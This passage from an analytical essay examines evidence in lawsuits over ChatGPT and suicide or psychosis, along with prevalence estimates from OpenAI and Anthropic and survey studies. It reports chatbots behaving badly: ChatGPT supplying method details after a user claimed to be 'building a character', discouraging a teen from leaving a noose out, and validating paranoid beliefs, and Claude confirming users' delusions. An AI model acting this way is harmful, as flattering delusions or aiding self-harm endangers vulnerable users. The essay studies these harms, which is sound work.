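Chatbots tend to write much longer messages than their users, and one long reply can mention suicide several times, so ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions may be less damning than they sound, even though they are six times Adam's own. Some of them probably come from the referrals that OpenAI counts in its favour, because the main US crisis line is called the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. If ChatGPT named it once in each of 100 referrals, that would account for about 8% of the 1,275.

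The complaint also describes Adam going from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. If "a few dozen" means 30, his total use also grew tenfold, and the share of his messages about self-harm did not change. If it means 60, the share doubled. The difference matters for a claim that the conversations became darker, but less for a claim that OpenAI had enough warning, because a tenfold increase in suicidal messages is alarming however much else he was writing about.

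OpenAI's count has the same weakness. If 110 of Adam's messages called for a referral, 100 referrals would cover about 91% of them, which would be a good record. If 377 did, 100 referrals would cover only about a quarter. Even a high percentage would not excuse what ChatGPT wrote the other times.

A single exchange can add to both sides' totals. On 21 March, Adam asked about a suicide method, and ChatGPT responded with crisis resources. He then wrote that he was building a character, and ChatGPT answered. OpenAI can count this exchange as a referral, and the family can count it as instruction. The complaint quotes the harmful answer at length but summarizes the referral in five bracketed words. The full log would show how often this sequence occurred, which would be more useful than either total.

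### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require. When someone blames a product for an illness or a death, courts often distinguish general causation, which is whether the product can cause that kind of harm at all, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in this person.

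In a suit from October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Doctors know that stopping such drugs can cause dangerous seizures, so general causation should be easy to prove. The log could show the schedule, and the main question would be whether she followed it and died as a result. In the delusion and suicide cases, both general causation and causation in the individual case are in dispute. The plaintiffs in the November cases assert in their petition that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", but their experts will have to defend that claim.

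Some courts connect the two halves through the relative risk (RR), which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people:

probability that the exposure caused a given case = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in 100,000 people become psychotic without heavy chatbot use and 30 in 100,000 with it. The relative risk is 1.5, and if chatbots cause the difference, they caused 10 of every 30 cases among heavy users. That is a serious harm, but the probability that chatbots caused any one plaintiff's psychosis is only a third, too low to win on this statistic alone. The probability passes 50% only when heavy use more than doubles the risk. This calculation can also underestimate the probability if chatbots mainly bring forward illnesses that would have come later. Neither donated logs nor case reports can supply the relative risk, because they have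 no unexposed group.

Evidence about the individual can raise or lower the probability that the chatbot caused the harm. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't by themselves defeat his parents' claim. But the instruction normally includes the rule that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Jurors therefore face the same counterfactual question as researchers, although they need less certainty to answer it. Suicide makes the legal question harder because courts have often, with some exceptions, treated it as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation.

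Several of OpenAI's arguments are about who else was responsible. Euronews (2025) reports that the company blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of ChatGPT. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a copy of an NBC News story, adds that OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's failure to heed warnings and to other people's failure to respond to his distress. Jurors could accept all of this and still find that ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

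Judges decide which experts the jury may hear. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California's Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude opinions that are speculative or rest on material that can't support them. Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, which suggests considering whether a method can be tested, how often it is wrong, and whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it.

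An expert who applied Moore and colleagues' codes to a plaintiff's log could at least report error rates. But opposing counsel would point out that human coders confirmed only 3 of 10 flags for encouraging self-harm. The plaintiff's lawyer can avoid this problem by reading the worst replies aloud, which jurors can understand without an expert.

### Would Adam have died anyway?

J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, told PolitiFact that ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to. This is weak evidence of causation, because someone who spends nearly four hours a day with a chatbot will often have used it shortly before anything that happens to them.

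The order of events is more informative. Adam's first suicide attempt in the complaint's chronology came within a day of ChatGPT describing the method he used. But on 10 March, before that description, he had told ChatGPT that he had prepared to kill himself many times and had never gone through with it. A jury could reasonably conclude that the chatbot's information affected how, and perhaps when, he made the attempt, but it is harder to conclude that he would have stayed safe without it.

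I think the exchange of 27 March is the family's best evidence on this point. Adam wrote about leaving the noose out, which might have led someone to intervene, and ChatGPT discouraged him. To connect this reply to his death two weeks later, jurors would have to infer three things that are plausible but not in the log: that he would have left the noose out, that his family would have found it in time, and that they could have got him effective help.

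His last conversation is similarly ambiguous. ChatGPT mentioned that he had set 1 August as the date of his suicide, but he died on 11 April. The conversation may have brought his death forward, but suicidal crises can be sudden, and the date may never have been firm.

Psychiatrists can go beyond the log with a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. But the people who knew Adam best are also suing, so the case could influence even honest memories. Evidence about home life can also be contentious. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides in the social media trials have fought over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence.

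### What OpenAI could have foreseen

A log is much better evidence of whether a company could have foreseen a harm than of what caused it. Adam told ChatGPT about his suicide attempts and sent it photographs of his injuries. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16. It would be hard to argue that nothing in the conversations pointed to a risk of suicide.

It is less clear what OpenAI's systems detected. Edelson PC reports that 181 of the 377 flagged messages had a confidence score above 50%, and 23 scored above 90%, so more than half scored 50% or less. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint treats the flags as a record of what OpenAI's systems tracked in real time.

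The scores come from OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can also use. If the family's lawyers ran the messages through it after Adam's death, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, not what its systems recorded at the time. Only the company's internal records can show whether the same flags appeared while he was alive and whether any employee saw them.

Adam's last photograph showed a noose, and the tool gave it a self-harm score of 0%. This helps the family argue that the safeguards were defective, especially after months of messages about suicide. But the score also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's systems detected the danger in that image and failed to act on it.

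Documents about the product as a whole may be more useful here than Adam's messages. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint also cites OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4o, in which the model handled 100% of self-harm instruction prompts correctly in single-message tests but only 73.5% in longer conversations. These results are evidence, independent of Adam's case, of a weakness in the product. But OpenAI published them after he died, so the family still has to show what the company knew earlier.

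Foreseeability is also in dispute in the suits over mass shootings. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In other shooting cases, Edelson PC (2026) alleges that OpenAI failed to act even when a shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. A donated log could never show what the company did with its information.

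### What discovery can add

OpenAI's servers may still hold some of what donated files lack, such as time stamps and deleted replies. Lawyers can also ask for the model version behind each reply, the hidden instructions and memories the model used, and any classifier scores from the time. The version matters in Adam's case because he died about two weeks before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew for being too sycophantic. That update cannot have contributed to his death, though GPT-4o may already have been sycophantic.

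Internal documents could explain why the product worked as it did. The complaint alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules on suicide and self-harm on 12 February 2025, and that Adam's use "skyrocketed" afterwards. One person's use can rise for many reasons, including worsening depression. If OpenAI's records showed a sudden increase in self-harm conversations among millions of users that week, the rule change would be a much better explanation for Adam's increased use. Without such an increase, the family would have to rely on other evidence.

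Discovery could also supply logs from unharmed users, which the donated logs lack. In a copyright dispute with news publishers, OpenAI offered 20 million ChatGPT logs, about 0.5% of its total, then tried to hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. National Law Review reports that a magistrate judge rejected this, and a district judge upheld the ruling, because the other logs were relevant too. The logs are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to aggregoctt's repost of the news story *OpenAI slams court order that lets NYT read 20 million complete user chats*.

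That sample ends before the harms in the ChatGPT cases, and the publishers have it under a protective order, so other researchers can't simply reuse it. But plaintiffs could cite the ruling as precedent to ask for a random sample of GPT-4o conversations from early 2025, then check whether the chatbot gave ordinary users the same kind of replies. OpenAI might also want the comparison if it expects that ordinary users got such replies and came to no harm.

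The petitioners expect to need terabytes of data, at least 20 company witnesses and 15 experts for eight cases. The public will probably see most of this material only in part, if at all.

### Disputes over the complete logs

The Raines could read Adam's conversations because they had his devices. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, had no ordinary way to export the conversations in its case because the user was her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. He killed her and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had validated his paranoid beliefs. First County Bank, which represents her estate, sued OpenAI that December.

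Much of what the public knows about Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT comes from videos he posted online. These are also selective, because a man who believes in a conspiracy has reason to post the replies that agree with him and leave out any that don't. The complete log could therefore make ChatGPT look better than the videos do, but it could also make it look worse, particularly if it covers the days before the killing. According to the news aggregator Feedbagel's summary of an Ars Technica report, the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of selectively withholding ChatGPT data. Neither side can claim to have the full context until both have the same log.

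In the Raine case, OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity, so the public can't read them. In an update of 17 December 2025, the company wrote that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. There are good reasons to protect a dead teenager's private messages, but outsiders can't check the count of more than 100 referrals without the transcripts.

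In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including Raine, the Adams case and the seven from November. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The order paused the cases until a coordination judge was in place and barred discovery motions in the meantime, so nobody could ask the court to force the release of missing logs. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, probably because the plaintiffs had listed one more that the judge declined to include.

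### Rulings and settlements

The number of suits has kept growing. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* gives a later total of 19 coordinated cases, and Tech Justice Law announced three new suits against OpenAI in October 2026. These totals partly reflect how many clients the law firms have found and accepted. No jury appears to have yet decided whether a chatbot caused a suicide or a psychosis.

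The first wrongful-death case of this kind went furthest before it ended. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling wasn't a finding that Character.AI caused Sewell's death.

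In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose. A settlement is not necessarily an admission, because a company can have good reason to pay even when it expects to win. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing $30 million and expects a trial to cost $4 million. Its expected cost of going to trial is $3 million plus $4 million, so any settlement below $7 million saves money on average. It may pay more to avoid bad publicity or to keep internal documents private. A company that expected to lose would settle too, so outsiders who don't know the terms can't tell from a settlement which outcome the company expected.

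A defendant could also win without the court deciding what caused the harm. OpenAI also argues that Section 230 blocks the Raines' claims. This US law shields online platforms from liability for content that other people provide. If a court accepted that argument, the case could end without anyone deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. Settlements also limit what researchers can learn, because they usually end discovery before experts have tested the complete log in open court.

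## How common are these harms among all users?

Donated logs, case reports and lawsuits all start with someone who was harmed, so collecting more of them doesn't establish what share of users are harmed. The Human Line Project had counted 350 cases by March 2026. Those cases would represent 35,000 people if one affected person in 100 contacts the group, or 3.5 million if one in 10,000 does, and nobody knows which is closer. The 38 Danish cases in Petrova's account come from a known number of patients but an unknown number of chatbot users. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Chatbot Risks Take Center Stage*, a report from a psychiatry conference, mentions numerous cases of psychosis but no epidemiological data on how common they are.

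The companies that run chatbots do have a denominator, because their systems process everyone's conversations.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's blog post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of users who show each of three kinds of distress. The last column of the table multiplies that share by 800 million, the number of weekly users Sam Altman had recently given, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

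| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | Users, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The newsletter Platformer did the same multiplication and called the results "disturbingly large in absolute terms". Adding the rows gives 2.96 million, but that total overcounts people who show more than one kind of sign. The suicide percentage for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

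All of these figures are based on text, not diagnoses. Besides people who were already ill, the 0.07% could include someone writing a convincing monologue for a play. It may also leave out some people whom ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI classifies isolated delusions as a less severe signal, but the published percentage refers to possible emergencies. Someone excited about an impossible mathematical theory, as Allan Brooks was, might not look like an emergency.

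We also cannot turn a weekly rate into a yearly one without knowing whether the same people appear every week. If they do, about 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania over a year. If the people are entirely new each week, the yearly total is 52 times as high, at about 29 million, or 3.6% of users. OpenAI has not said where the true figure falls in this range.

The shares of users and messages together suggest roughly how much each flagged person wrote. Since 0.01% is a seventh of 0.07%, the average flagged user accounts for about a seventh as many worrying messages as the average user has messages in total. If the average user has 28 messages a week (an invented number), the average flagged user has four worrying ones. That average could mean that most flagged users had one bad conversation, or that a few wrote hundreds of delusional messages and the rest wrote one each. The people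 who donate logs resemble the few who wrote hundreds, and outsiders can't tell how many such users there are.

OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change, and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

### Is there a newer figure?

OpenAI does not seem to have published a second set of prevalence estimates. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users by February but no new prevalence figures. At the old rate, 0.07% of 900 million would be 630,000 people, but there is little reason to assume the rate stayed the same while the users and models changed.

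Other announcements concern ChatGPT's replies. For example, OpenAI reports that giving GPT-5.5 Instant more context about a user's earlier conversations improved its performance by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Better replies could matter a great deal to suicidal users, but this figure doesn't measure how many users are suicidal.

OpenAI's first report on teenagers, published in October 2026, said they spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These figures measure use, not harm, and some teenagers could still be very heavy users despite the low average. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent 11 minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

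According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes when ChatGPT reminded them to take a break. The company takes this as a sign that its measures are working. But some of those teenagers would have stopped in that time anyway, and only a comparison with teenagers who got no reminder could show how many.

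### False alarms

Rare conditions are hard to count even with a good detector. In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A hypothetical example shows how much even a low false-positive rate can inflate a prevalence estimate. Suppose that 100 of a million users (one in 10,000) are in a psychotic or manic emergency. A detector with 95% recall would find 95 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other 999,900 users, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 flagged users, or about 9%, would be in an emergency. Counting every flagged user as a real case would give a prevalence of 0.11% instead of 0.01%, which is about eleven times too high.

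We can run the calculation backwards to see what OpenAI's 0.07% would mean if it were simply the share of users that a detector flagged:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

| Recall | False alarms among unaffected users | True rate | Users, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 0.074% | 590,000 |
| 95% | 0.03% | 0.042% | 340,000 |
| 95% | 0.06% | 0.011% | 84,000 |
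| 50% | 0.01% | 0.120% | 960,000 |

If a detector wrongly flagged 0.07% of unaffected users, it would produce OpenAI's entire figure even if nobody was ill. A detector that missed half of the real cases could make the problem look smaller than it is. To interpret the 0.07%, we would need to know the false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. OpenAI may have corrected for these errors before publishing, but its post doesn't give the error rates or describe how it corrected for them.

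False alarms can also make heavy users look more disturbed than they are, because a detector that checks every message has more chances to be wrong about someone who writes more. If it wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, a far lower error rate than the annotator's on the donated logs, it would flag about 0.1% of healthy people who send ten messages and 3% of those who send 300.

### Ill by coincidence

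Some ChatGPT users would have a first episode of psychosis in any given week even if chatbots were harmless. The incidence varies between countries and age groups, so take 25 first episodes per 100,000 people a year as a round working figure. For 800 million users, that gives:

800,000,000 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 200,000 a year, or about 3,800 a week

With 15 per 100,000 it would be about 2,300 a week, and with 50 it would be about 7,700.

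Age may increase the number of chatbot users who develop psychosis by coincidence. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* gives 18 to 21 as the peak years for the onset of psychosis and cites data from RAND, a research institute, showing that 22% of Americans in that age group use generative AI for mental health advice. Even if this use were unrelated to psychosis, we would expect about 22% of Americans who become psychotic at that age to use AI this way. Many of them would have chat logs, some of them full of delusions.

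Coincidence alone could therefore produce many convincing accounts of harm. Even if all of the Human Line Project's 350 cases involved psychosis, they would be fewer than one in 500 of the first episodes expected among ChatGPT users in a year. The 350 people may well be right that a chatbot harmed them, but a count this small can't rule out coincidence.

OpenAI's figure of 560,000 users is nearly 150 times the number of new illnesses expected in a week, so new illnesses can't account for it, but existing ones could. If we also assume that one user in 200 lives with a psychotic or bipolar disorder, that is 4 million people, and only 14% of them would have to show signs in a given week.

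A serious harm could also go unnoticed in these figures. If chatbots raised the number of first episodes by 10%, an extra 20,000 people a year would have one, or about 385 a week. If each stayed ill for eight weeks, about 3,100 of them would be ill at any one time, roughly 0.5% of the 560,000. Nobody could detect a change that small in an estimate with unknown error rates.

### Anthropic's study of Claude

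Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a more detailed analysis, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. A language model graded each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

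Distorted beliefs are the closest match to the harms in the donated logs. A conversation is rated "moderate" if Claude validates a questionable belief and "severe" if it confirms a delusion, though fabricated information also counts as severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of harm was less common, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Milder problems are more common. A closer analysis covers 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, or about 0.5% of the sample if that is all of them.

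Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted.

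The researchers think these rates are probably a lower bound, because people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. But false alarms could also make the rates too high. The margin of error for the 0.048% rate (0.045% to 0.052%) is narrow because the sample is huge, but it accounts only for random variation in which conversations were sampled, not for mistakes in grading them.

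The reported check on the grading is also lenient. The model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", the level that matters most here. An earlier screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so it lost slightly more than one in ten.

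Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% aren't comparable, because OpenAI counted users who wrote something worrying, while Anthropic counted conversations, largely according to what Claude wrote back. If every user had ten conversations a week and the severe ones fell at random, about 0.8% of users would have at least one that week. If a few people had most of the severe conversations, the share would be far lower. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation in isolation, so they can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones, but they expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

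The study shows that the spirals in donated logs are not just a product of who donates, because similar ones occurred among users who were not recruited as victims. Claude told some of these users that their theories about being watched were "CONFIRMED", and most of the conversations with distorted beliefs escalated.

These harms are rare in ordinary use, but about 40% of that use is software development, where users seldom express delusions that a chatbot could endorse. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in under 1% of software conversations and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. To find out whether chatbots treated the donors unusually, we would want to know how chatbots reply to other people who bring up an implausible belief, which an average that includes coding conversations doesn't show.

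### A rise in 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead studied the trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the rise began. But the rise happened gradually over several months, which suggests the new models were not the only cause. Conversations about high-risk topics also became more common, though the rates rose within those topics too.

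The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model stops making the errors, the 500 complaints disappear, and the same 30 conversations make up 6% of the ratings instead of 3%. Sharma and colleagues can't separate this explanation from the others, and they don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

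Researchers also found that users gave disempowering conversations a thumbs up more often than average. A company that looked for this harm only in user complaints would miss much of it.

### A few users with most of the emotion

Averages can hide a small group whose experience is very different. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. They were looking for emotional cues such as loneliness, affection and pet names, not for delusions or suicidal plans.

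One study compared a random sample of people who talked to ChatGPT through its Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who were among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The power users showed more emotional cues on every classifier. But even among the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers. Some people in the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

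About 400 users had enough English conversations and also answered a survey. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the labels measure something real. However, the survey had its own selection problem because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

Phang and colleagues also followed power users over time. Emotional cues mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in these people's lives caused the increase. OpenAI did not collect basic personal details such as gender, so it was unlikely to know about life events such as a divorce.

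### What a company can see

Telemetry includes users who came to no harm, and the company can also compare it with the dates of changes to its models. When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it days later, it could in principle have compared signs of delusion before, during and after. Users' mental states had no effect on when the update arrived, so a sudden rise and fall in those signs would have been good evidence that the update affected them.

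OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison, and it may not have had the measurements to make one. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigations team was then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

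OpenAI had a study of emotional use, which suggested that very heavy use went with signs of dependence. Safety researchers proposed prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and that the proposal stalled for months.

Even a company that looks for distress in its chat logs can see only signs of it, not what happened to the user. When someone stops writing after a suicidal message, the log ends the same way whether that person died, went to hospital, fell asleep or switched to another chatbot. OpenAI says it reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80%, but this figure doesn't measure outcomes either, because it comes from judging ChatGPT's replies against the company's own rules. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with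 each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Who gets to check

Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has argued that AI companies tend to share information suggesting they are handling mental health problems well. Raicu quotes him and notes that OpenAI reported its 65% to 80% improvement in the subtitle of its October post.

The criticism is fair, but the companies have also published unfavorable findings. OpenAI must have expected headlines about a million suicidal users, and Anthropic reported a rising trend that it couldn't explain. The bigger problem may be the figures that companies don't publish. Without a second set of estimates, outsiders can't tell whether the rates have risen or fallen since October 2025.

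The companies' main reason for sharing so little is privacy. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and many would be horrified if a stranger read them. Phang and colleagues had software label the conversations without any person reading them, and stored only the labels. Anthropic's researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations. But researchers can't count the false alarms unless someone reads the flagged conversations.

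Privacy is a much weaker reason for keeping the methods secret. Anthropic published its grading instructions, as did Phang and colleagues, so other researchers can apply both sets to donated logs. OpenAI's October post only outlines its classifications.

OpenAI has staff who read some conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name someone for the company to notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a concern. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. Even so, the group could read a random sample of a few hundred flagged conversations, and OpenAI could publish the share that raised real concerns without revealing anything about individual users.

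Outsiders can test a detector by writing worrying messages themselves. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the non-profit Common Sense Media, reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account. The parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that the alerts can take hours to become active and that most of the tests may have ended before then. According to 凤凰网, Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some accounts early enough and that only accounts with weeks of such conversations had produced alerts.

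Alerting a parent may require stronger evidence than counting a conversation as worrying, so this test can't show how many people the October estimates missed. OpenAI could settle part of the argument by disclosing how often its alerts fail, which the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists as a gap.

The journalist Laura Reiley's daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, died by suicide in February 2025 after discussing suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. Reiley wants OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died, according to Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. OpenAI responded that it continues to work with clinicians to strengthen its safeguards. Reiley's proposal would let researchers link conversations to deaths, which telemetry alone does not allow, but they would also need conversations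 from similar users who survived. Without that comparison, the larger dataset would have the same limitation as donated logs.

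## What do cohort studies and randomised trials find?

OpenAI can read its users' chats but can't follow what happens to them outside those chats. In a cohort study, researchers recruit people before anyone knows who will fall ill, ask about their chatbot use and health, and ask again months later. The sample therefore includes users who stay well, who are missing from the donated logs, and the dates of the answers show whether heavy use came before or after the symptoms.

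A cohort study can't fully separate the effects of chatbot use from those of whatever led people to it. Researchers can adjust for what they measured, such as age and income, but someone who talks to a chatbot at night because they have stopped sleeping may look like any other heavy user in a survey. Randomly assigning who gets the chatbot puts roughly equal numbers of poor sleepers in each group, and likewise people with a family history of psychosis, even if nobody asked about it. Provided that few people drop out, any later difference between the groups comes from the chatbot or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

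### Depression among US adults

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-symptom depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Daily AI users scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62), after adjustment for age, income and similar characteristics. Daily users also had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression than everyone else.

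In Perlis and colleagues' survey, personal use of AI was associated with higher depression scores, but use for work or school was not. Like Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, it questioned each person only once. Perlis and colleagues write that AI use could be causing the depression, the depression could be causing the AI use, or neither could be causing the other.

The same group then tried to estimate the causal effect of AI use on depression in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). In a target trial emulation, researchers describe the experiment they would run if they could assign people to use AI, then analyse survey data to match that experiment as closely as possible. The group compared people who used AI at least several times a week with everyone else and looked at depression scores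 in a later survey. The average difference was −0.18 points, slightly in the frequent users' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59, so the data are consistent with a small benefit, no effect or a small harm.

HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as suggesting that earlier snapshot findings "may have arisen from confounding". That is plausible, but the two studies also measured different things. One compared daily users with people who never used AI, and the other grouped occasional users with non-users. The emulated trial came out later, but its data end on 8 January 2025, before the snapshot survey began. ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats and its sycophantic update both arrived in April 2025. Most of the dated harms in the Human Line Project's accounts began in that month or later, so a null result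 from 2024 is weak evidence about them.

Dropout is a bigger problem, because only 3,109 of the 19,099 people in the first survey (16.3%) returned for the follow-up. If AI made 100 of 1,000 frequent users severely depressed, and 16% of the healthy users but only 4% of the depressed ones returned, the follow-up would contain 144 healthy users and four depressed ones. The rate of severe depression would then appear to be 2.7% instead of 10%. Weighting can correct for this only as far as people's earlier answers predict who will become depressed and leave.

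The average could also hide a badly affected minority. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, the follow-up included about 470 of them. If one in 25 of these had gone from mild symptoms to severe ones, a rise of 15 points, and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by 0.6 points, almost exactly the upper end of the confidence interval. Perlis and colleagues looked for subgroups that responded differently and found no significant sign of any, but 470 users are too few to reveal a small subgroup. They acknowledge that they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people.

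The PHQ-9 also has no questions about delusions. Someone who believes they have just solved physics may be sleeping badly but otherwise feel wonderful, and could score quite low.

### Loneliness over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, asked only about social uses of AI, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions, rather than general use, which includes a lot of spreadsheets and homework. They surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, gives the sample as 2,149 people, of whom 26% to 30% reported social use in each survey.

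People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later, and people whose social use had increased tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This is consistent with isolation and social chatbot use reinforcing each other.

However, the second of those links depends on how the researchers measured loneliness. They measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is the more stable of the two, so chatbots would be less likely to shift it within months. That may be right, but an effect on only one of two measures is weaker evidence than an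 effect on both. Folk and Dunn also call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

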